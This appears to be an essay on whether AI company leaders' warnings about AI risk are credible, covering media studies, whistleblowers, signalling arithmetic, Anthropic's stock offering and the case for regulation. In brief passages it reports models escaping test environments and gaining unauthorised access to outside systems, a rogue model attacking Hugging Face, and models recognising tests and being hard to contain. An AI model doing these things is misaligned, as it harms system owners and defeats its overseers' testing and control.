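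A company also has less control over the news when an incident affects someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart last summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The owner of a hacked system can notice the attack and go public, so silence would have been risky. The companies still had most of the information about why the incidents happened and how they responded. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman visited Congress and told reporters that the rogue model had been permanently deactivated. He answered "not really" when asked whether the attack had come up in his meetings, according to reporters' notes collected in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Members of Congress are among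 the few outsiders who can question an AI company leader in person, but they seem to have made little use of that opportunity during this visit.

The public should expect to hear more about dangers that show how powerful a company's model is than about its staff's careless mistakes, because the company can gain from disclosing the dangers and lose from disclosing the mistakes. This is only a tendency, since both companies made the summer's announcements despite the embarrassment.

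### Whom journalists quote

News coverage influences opinion most on new technologies that people have little personal experience with, according to research cited in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Many people now use chatbots, but that doesn't teach them about models that only a company's staff can use.

Researchers have been counting whose voices appear in AI news since at least 2018, when the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Its *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reported that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) studied a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. The media-analysis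 firm CARMA has since done two much larger counts in 500 leading outlets around the world. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 2025, and *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers the first half of 2026.

| Source | Coverage studied | Industry or executives | Academics | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Six British outlets, 2018 | 33% | About 17% | About 5–6% |
| Barakat | The New York Times, early 2024 | 67% | Within the other 33% | Within the other 33% |
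| CARMA | 12,000 articles, 37 markets, 2025 | 43% (chief executives only) | Not given | Not given |
| Sanchis | 6,006 articles, 45 markets, early 2026 | 55% (30% chief executives, 25% other executives) | 14% | 22% (regulators) |

In all of these studies, industry gets far more space than academics do. The rows don't show a trend, because the studies counted different things in different places. CARMA's two figures for chief executives, 43% and 30%, come from different sets of countries. The summary of the 2026 study puts chief executives at "almost half" of commentators, but the study's chart gives 30%. The chart is more reliable because its categories add up to 100%.

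None of these studies isolates news about AI risk. In the 2026 sample, articles with chief executives were the most positive, largely because the executives talked about productivity, innovation and growth, and some of them ran banks that merely use AI. The figures are therefore good evidence that journalists habitually turn to executives for comment on AI, but weaker evidence about whom they quote on its dangers. However, Amodei's share of the coverage of AI leaders rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in early 2026, behind only Musk and Altman, which suggests that warnings are getting more attention. Sanchis attributes the rise to Anthropic's clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI.

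Journalists also describe insiders and outsiders differently. Barakat found that the New York Times called people from technology companies "AI experts" but called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert". The label is accurate about unreleased models, which the professor probably hasn't seen, though it may seem unfair to someone who has studied AI for decades.

CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries about whom they trust on AI. Academics came first, and chief executives were among the least trusted, in line with the American polls on AI company leaders. Yet executives have the best access to the most advanced models, which academics usually can't study until they are released.

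### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Researchers could test whether the source of a warning affects how people respond to it by showing everyone the same warning, but attributing it to a chief executive for some people and to an academic, an official or a former employee for others. They have run few such experiments on AI risk.

One experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes fairly close to testing whether a warning's author affects how people react to it. AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee; and Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose warning was mainly about other technologies. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. The passages made different arguments in different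 styles, so a stronger reaction to Russell than to Aschenbrenner could be due to the text rather than the author. Experts may also react differently from the general public.

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, varied the source more cleanly, though the subject was false news. The experiment showed 2,049 people online warning labels from a social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI system. All four labels significantly reduced trust in the false information compared with no label, and the AI label worked modestly better than the others. Its advantage was clear among people with low trust in news organisations and absent among those with high trust. If these results carry over to AI risk, a warning can have some effect whoever gives it, and the messenger matters most for people who distrust the usual one. They may not carry over, because it is much easier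 to make someone doubt a news item than to convince them that a technology could cause a catastrophe.

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found that messages from untrustworthy sources became more credible over time, because people forgot where they had heard them. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) describes this "sleeper effect". An executive's warning might gain credibility in the same way once people forget who gave it. But Altman and Amodei keep repeating their warnings under their own names, which reminds people of the source.

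Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator*, tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. People read a statement in which either a criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, since he stood to lose from them.

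Amodei's call for binding rules on Anthropic resembles the criminal's call for stronger courts in the 1966 experiment, but only for listeners who think the rules would hurt Anthropic. The 26% of Americans who call such warnings marketing presumably don't, and neither does Sacks, who expects the rules to favour large companies. The same warning can therefore seem brave to one listener and self-serving to another. The experiment also measured only whether the speaker changed people's minds, not whether he was right.

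*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulating it, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to. This is only a correlation, but it raises the possibility that executives who win the public's trust by warning about AI could weaken support for the rules they are asking for.

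### Employees who speak out

Four days before Amodei's first essay, a warning reached a wide audience without any executive's help. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. The next day his post had more than 115 million views, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

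Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what would come later, because he thought that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

So his resignation is not evidence of wrongdoing at Anthropic, but it is better evidence about what he could see for himself, such as his colleagues' beliefs and the models' behaviour. He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that models recognising when they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If he is right about the tests, the companies also lack reliable information about their models, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it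 than elsewhere.

Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The Associated Press counted two current employees who agreed with the post. Hubinger's reply deserves particular weight because he runs the relevant research and spoke under his own name while keeping his job. It also suggests that Anthropic tolerates at least some public criticism from its staff.

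In November, more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic gave a more alarming account. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

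With two dozen sources, the story is unlikely to be the work of a single disgruntled employee. But the sources are unnamed, and readers can't tell how many of them had seen the tests. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days later, Amodei confirmed some of the reporting in his second essay. According to VandeHei and Allen, he confirmed later releases and delayed training, which are much less worrying than models that nobody can contain. Although employees had already spoken out, the public didn't learn which part of their account was right until a chief executive confirmed it.

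According to Mills, one solution some people see is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through specific products. That could reduce misuse, but it would also widen the gap between what companies and outsiders know about the models, because independent researchers usually can't test a model until it is released.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

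An employee who warns the public may risk being sued and losing their job and a large amount of stock. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and the company dropped the terms. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

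California filled part of this gap in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on frontier AI. It forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

The protection, however, covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many of the engineers who build the models. They are protected only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Coxon and the sources in November reached the public by posting on X or talking to a journalist, which the law does not protect. Coxon's complaint would have been hard to fit into the law anyway, because he feared where the race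 would lead and did not allege a specific danger at Anthropic. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

There is a reasonable case for sending these reports to officials first. An employee who publishes everything could reveal trade secrets or teach attackers how to misuse a model, and an attorney general can investigate in ways a newspaper can't. But the public then learns of the danger only if the officials decide to disclose it.

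### What outsiders can see

Most independent experts work from what companies release or disclose. Academics can test a model once it is on sale, and they can examine the inner workings of models that anyone may download. Researchers with no stake in a company can find faults that its staff missed or played down. But their work lags behind what the companies know, and it can't cover a model that is never released, such as Anthropic's "Model 2".

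The *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, has the same limitation. It is one of the best independent summaries of AI risk because experts from many countries assess the published research, but they have no special right to inspect unreleased models. In December 2024, after the first full edition had been written, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model. Bengio added a note about o3, but he had to rely on the results that OpenAI had shared.

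Government testers can see more than the public. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested some models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so this access depended on the companies' continued cooperation.

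Officials can also withhold what they know. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. It cited what the Council on Foreign Relations called "undefined national security concerns", and the public did not learn what the danger was.

Altman told reporters in Congress that he was open to mandatory testing before deployment, but that the "right version matters a lot". If "deployment" means only public release, the tests could come after a company has already started using the model itself. Evaluators embedded in the company could check that earlier use.

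*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* makes the more unusual proposal that a company's rivals inspect its models. Once a company began using a new model internally, it would have to give researchers at other AI companies access too. Rivals have the skill to find a model's faults and a commercial reason to publicise them. But they could also use the model to speed up their own research, and the public would still learn about AI risk from people who work for AI companies.

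## Can a warning be believed when the speaker profits from AI?

A warning from someone who profits from AI is evidence of danger only if that person would have been less likely to give it if AI were safe. Anthropic is the hardest case. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing, the company warned investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". It then raised $81.3 billion by selling them shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

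People explain such warnings in three main ways, each with different implications.

- **Sincere belief.** If the leaders mean what they say, they should have said it before they stood to profit, and they should accept some costs for saying it. Experts whom no AI company pays should often agree with them.
- **Advertising.** If leaders warn in order to make their products look powerful, they should dwell on what the models can do, grow louder when they need investors, and go quiet when a warning would hurt sales.
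- **Distraction.** If leaders want to hide the harm AI already does, such as fraud or lost jobs, they should talk about extinction and avoid those subjects. Their listeners should also end up caring less about present harms.

Some critics suspect that companies warn about AI because they want rules that would shut out smaller rivals, but whether rules would do so depends on what they contain. Motives can also overlap, since a chief executive can believe a warning and notice that it impresses investors.

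### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that requires giving up so much that someone who did not believe the message would be unlikely to take it. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of job applicants. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one. Expense alone does not make a signal convincing, because a company that saw no danger might also give up $1 billion in sales if it gained as much from good publicity.

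Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener partly share interests, and that it can convey more the closer those interests are. AI company leaders presumably want to avoid extinction as much as anyone, but they gain far more than most people from taking a risk that turns out well.

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the speaker benefits from giving it even if the danger isn't real. In a hypothetical example, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. A company leader publishes a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real, and 60% of the time if it isn't, because warnings attract attention. In 100 cases, the danger would be real in 20, and the leader would warn in 18 of those. The leader would also warn in 48 of the 80 safe cases. Only 18 of the 66 warnings would be correct, so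 hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to about 27%.

Suppose a tech leader would do something expensive, such as holding back a profitable model, 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not.

| What the leader does | Cases with real danger (of 20) | Cases without (of 80) | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning | 18 | 48 | 18 ÷ 66 = 27% |
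| Takes a costly step | 12 | 8 | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |

The costly step is much better evidence of danger than a warning, because a leader who saw no danger would seldom take that step. A warning is 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't (90 ÷ 60), while the costly step is six times as likely (60 ÷ 10).

The same warning from several leaders is weaker evidence when their warnings aren't independent. Two independent warnings that required no sacrifice from the speakers would raise the estimate to 36%. But Altman and Amodei have similar financial interests and see similar evidence, so a listener who has already heard one of them learns less from the other.

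Much of the argument about hype is about how often a leader would warn if there were no danger, which this example puts at 60%. A cynic who puts it at 90% should still see a 20% chance of danger after a warning, while someone who puts it at 10% should raise their estimate from 20% to 69%.

### Can a warning also be a sales pitch?

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that a warning can be true and still help sell the product. He reasons that companies must seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history to justify the enormous sums invested in AI, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He thinks the warnings of Amodei and Coxon, the researcher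 who resigned from Anthropic in September, are part of the pitch whether or not the two intend it.

Serazio does not accuse anyone of lying, so evidence that the speakers are sincere can't refute him. His argument is a good reason to expect some warnings even from companies with safe products. That makes each warning weaker evidence of danger, but it is no reason to think the warnings are false.

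He offers less evidence that fear sells. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If advertisers expected talk of extinction to win over ordinary customers, they would presumably use it. Investors may react differently, since they are betting on how powerful AI will become.

The sales-pitch explanation also fits some warnings better than others. When Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws to release, it was also describing an impressive product. The Hugging Face attack was much worse advertising, because a business that wants help with everyday work has little use for agents like those. Warnings about misuse and warnings about loss of control both present a model as powerful, but the latter present it as unreliable rather than obedient.

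Amodei also passed up a good chance to advertise the danger. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. So8res is the pen name of Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to an answer when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares considers this evasive, and it may well be. But if Amodei were using fear to sell shares, he would probably have said yes, because the stock offering was two months away.

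### Scott Alexander's three replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls the cynical explanations "clearly false". His argument implies that the 60% in the example above should be much lower. He is not neutral about the danger, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress.

Alexander points out that experts with no stake in the big companies are worried too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, began warning the public in 2023. Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Others gave up money or positions. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also cites a large survey of AI researchers,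 most of them academics.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the fear, and Kokotajlo's refusal is about as clear a costly signal as the debate has produced. But neither shows that any particular chief executive is sincere. Alexander also overstates the case when he writes that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because he gives no comparable survey of company staff. Hinton worked at Google until he quit to speak out, so he isn't an example of someone who never had an affiliation. People who offer reassurance can also be suspected of a profit motive. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

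Alexander also argues that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a debate about the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. The record is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an ordinary employee at OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety. He said he hoped to get them to cooperate, which is roughly what he proposed in September 2026.

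For Amodei, this comes close to settling the question. He can't have invented the fear in 2013 to sell a product that Anthropic launched a decade later. The record also supports Altman, who wrote in a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. It supports Greg Brockman much less. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, and Hedley suggested a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalled, in a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise money and win. Brockman may have changed his mind before he and Altman published their memo in November 2026, but his early record is not evidence that he means it.

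Even if Amodei has feared AI since 2013, he could have timed his September 2026 warning to benefit Anthropic. But the Hugging Face attack explains the timing at least as well, and Altman gave equally strong warnings that month while delaying OpenAI's own stock offering.

Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be incredibly dumb, and Anthropic's filing for its stock offering partly supports him. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The filing mentions a court fight already under way over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump had attacked Amodei online in September. The Pentagon dispute was about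 military uses of AI rather than warnings about extinction, but a company interested only in sales would still have had good reason to say less.

This is the weakest of the three replies, though, because companies do make foolish decisions. It also doesn't address Serazio's argument that the warnings serve as a sales pitch, which can be true without any plot.

### Anthropic's stock offering and training delay

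The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is almost no evidence that Amodei believes it. American investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. Anthropic would probably have included this one whether or not he believed it.

The offering gave the people who run Anthropic much more to lose from a slowdown. NPR reported that each of the seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that the company's 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, although early employees will have far more than recent ones. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that safety decisions that were bad for profits would affect the share price, which would give investors reason to pressure the company.

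Anthropic has a safeguard against this, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models. He could make that promise easily, but because he made it so publicly, breaking it would be more embarrassing.

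Eleven days later he announced that he had delayed pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

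A company that saw no danger would not normally give its rivals six weeks, so the delay is some evidence that Anthropic believed its own warning, but outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount because of its own safety problems, which would mean that Anthropic gave up less by pausing. Dearnaley still considered the delay a serious step, partly because Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work.

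The timing is ambiguous too. Amodei announced the delay after the offering, which suggests he wasn't using it to sell shares, but he would also have waited if he had expected the news to frighten investors.

Amodei's theory of how Anthropic improves the industry makes its safety measures harder to read as signs that it fears AI. His November essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff and rivals copy it to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, responsible behaviour helps a company recruit, which offsets some of the burden. That is good for safety, but a company with no fear of AI might behave the same way to attract staff.

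The delay therefore probably falls between the two rows of the table. It is better evidence than another essay, but much weaker than the invented 60% and 10% imply. An embedded evaluator could make it more informative by reporting what Anthropic's researchers and computers did during those weeks.

A company's continued development of AI is weak evidence of whether its warnings are sincere. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* pointed to a contradiction in June 2026, when both companies were warning of danger while offering customers more free usage. Anthropic had also filed for its stock offering about a week after closing a $65 billion funding round. A company would behave this way if it did not believe its own warnings, or if it believed them but thought its rivals would build the technology anyway.

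Dearnaley gives an example of how such a belief can work. Suppose that Anthropic sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. Then it should keep going, even though it accepts a 20% chance of disaster. The argument's weak point is its assumption that Anthropic's participation leaves everything else unchanged. If Anthropic's progress makes everyone else hurry, the chance of a good outcome could fall below what it would have been had the company stayed out. Amodei concedes in his essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The leaders of every AI company can tell themselves that they are the careful ones, and this belief is convenient for someone who owns $20 billion of the shares.

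### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The nonprofit had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. The new statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

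*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges that the Center made against Anthropic: that it warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it weakened its safety policy by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The charge about investors is the most relevant to sincerity, because Serazio would expect the same thing to be called a danger to one audience and an asset to another. But it does not prove that Amodei is lying to either audience, since self-improvement could be very profitable for a while and then very dangerous.

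*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People like Soares think Anthropic is taking chances with a real danger, while people like Verdon generally think it exaggerates the danger. Their agreement is strong evidence that Anthropic's reputation for safety has suffered, but weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. Some signatories also run AI businesses, so the question of who profits applies to them too.

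Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Hendrycks is alleging self-deception, which is compatible with everything Alexander says about Amodei's sincerity.

Anthropic's public answers to its safety critics have been general. Ten days after the statement, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the company had tried to show that careful AI development could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. The same article quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, who said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". When Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic had replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest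 safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Neither answer addresses the charges, because a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still be unsafe.

Amodei's November essay comes closer to a reply. He admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing its influence as a leader against the risk of speeding up all AI developers, but says it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders would need to check how much it gave up.

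### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The leaders' behavior doesn't fit the distraction theory. Amodei has talked about job losses at least as bluntly as about extinction, and the rules he wants would cover cyberattacks, which AI already makes easier.

The theory's prediction about audiences also failed. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a three-part experiment with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different harms. Those who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants were much more concerned about immediate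 harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. Emma Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against the claim that readers have a fixed amount of worry. But reading a few headlines is different from following the news for years, and the experiment did not study journalists or politicians. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction risk could still take coverage and debate away from fraud or discrimination, even if voters care about all three.

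Critics also worry about how the companies use their staff and money. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic's safety policy has concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current models, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Hoes and Gilardi studied what the public worries about, not what companies work on, so their result does not refute Khlaaf's criticism.

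*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction has not moved people to sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the risk to their own lives. Based on a test of messages with 1,063 people, it recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. A company that wanted a worried but passive public might therefore prefer to talk about extinction. Nobody has shown that any company chose its message for this reason, and the leaders have been asking for laws, which seems inconsistent with wanting a passive public.

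### Sincere people can be wrong

Proof that Amodei believes his warnings would not show that they are accurate. The people with the best claim to sincerity disagree widely. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, has spoken of a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said publicly in September that his figure was above 10% within the next decade. They define the disaster somewhat differently, but definitions alone cannot explain a gap between 10% and 80%, so at least some of these sincere people must be far off.

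Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Hinton knew more about AI than almost anyone and had nothing to gain from being wrong, but in 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously read scans better within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still training them.

This also limits what a costly signal can show. In the worked example, the costly step raised the estimated chance of danger to 60% because the leader was much more likely to take it when the danger was real. That assumes leaders can tell dangerous AI from safe AI. If they would be equally frightened either way, even giving up their whole fortune would show only that they were frightened.

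A self-interested warning can still be true. A roofer who says a roof is about to leak wants the job, but the roof may leak anyway. The sensible response is to ask someone who wouldn't profit from the repair.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers come closest to that second opinion. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority.

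These results need caution, as the previous edition, which Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, shows. About 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, 2,778 people in all. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would exaggerate how worried the field is. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. In the extreme case where every researcher who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, the true share would be only 6% to 8%. The bias is probably much smaller than that, because the invitation revealed little about the questions, but nobody knows its size.

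Wording affected the answers even among people who did reply. Participants in the 2023 survey gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power. Other participants, asked for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because the first question also covered other causes, such as misuse, so its probability can't be lower. Many respondents probably had no settled number. The survey's dates for full automation also differed by almost 70 years, with 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations.

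Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing how to forecast its effects. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Both groups thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

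So the surveys are good evidence that serious worry about AI is common among people who don't work for the leading companies, but weak evidence for any exact probability. They also can't confirm the most specific and urgent parts of the leaders' warnings, such as Amodei's fear of a runaway group of agents within six to twelve months. That forecast is based on models and incidents from 2026, which the surveyed researchers had not seen.

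## Should governments or companies decide how AI is developed?

For now, company executives make most of the decision about how much risk to accept from frontier AI, which has to be made before anyone knows how large the risk is. They choose when to train a model, which tests to run and when their staff may start using it. Amodei and Altman both want governments to take part. Four arguments support government involvement: AI endangers people who never accepted the risk, a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, only public authorities can force companies to follow rules, and a decision this large needs democratic consent.

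### People who never accepted the risk

The consent argument has two factual premises: a company that builds frontier AI exposes outsiders to danger, and those outsiders can't escape it by taking their business elsewhere. Its moral premise is that nobody may impose a serious risk on other people just because they expect to profit from it. So the people in danger, or someone who answers to them, should help set the limit on that risk. Since company directors answer mainly to shareholders, a public authority should set the limit.

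The Hugging Face attack supports the factual premises on a small scale, since its targets were outsiders. Taken strictly, the moral premise would forbid ordinary activities such as driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Societies allow driving but impose speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance. The argument therefore supports public limits on AI development, but a ban would need further justification.

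Benefits to outsiders don't give companies the right to set the limits on AI development, just as a surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that will probably help. But those benefits do matter when deciding how strict the limits should be. A defender of the companies can point out, for example, that a new drug cures people who never agreed to the research behind it.

Zuckerberg's alternative is liability, which lets companies decide and makes them pay for any harm. This works only if they can pay. If a company worth $100 billion causes $300 billion of damage, it can lose only its $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the other two-thirds. Amodei's forecast of a runaway swarm of agents involves damage on about that scale, and liability could not be enforced after human extinction.

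### The race as a two-company game

Companies may race even if they would all prefer to go slower. Suppose two equally strong companies, A and B, must each choose whether to pace or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are scores for how good each outcome is for each company, with A's score first.

| | Company B paces | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
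| **Company A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both pace, they keep their customers and have time to make their models safe, so each gets 3. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both race, neither gains customers and both run more risk, so each gets 2.

Company A can't control whether B races or paces, so it considers both possibilities. If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is one point better either way. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't help, because breaking it still gains a point.

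A penalty for racing makes pacing the better choice if it is larger than the one point a company gains by racing. With a penalty of 1.5, racing scores 2.5 against a company that paces and 0.5 against one that races, while pacing still scores 3 and 1. With a penalty of exactly 1, the two choices score the same. If the penalty works, both companies pace, so neither is penalized and each scores 3 instead of 2. A company that is racing now can therefore sincerely ask for a law that penalizes racing.

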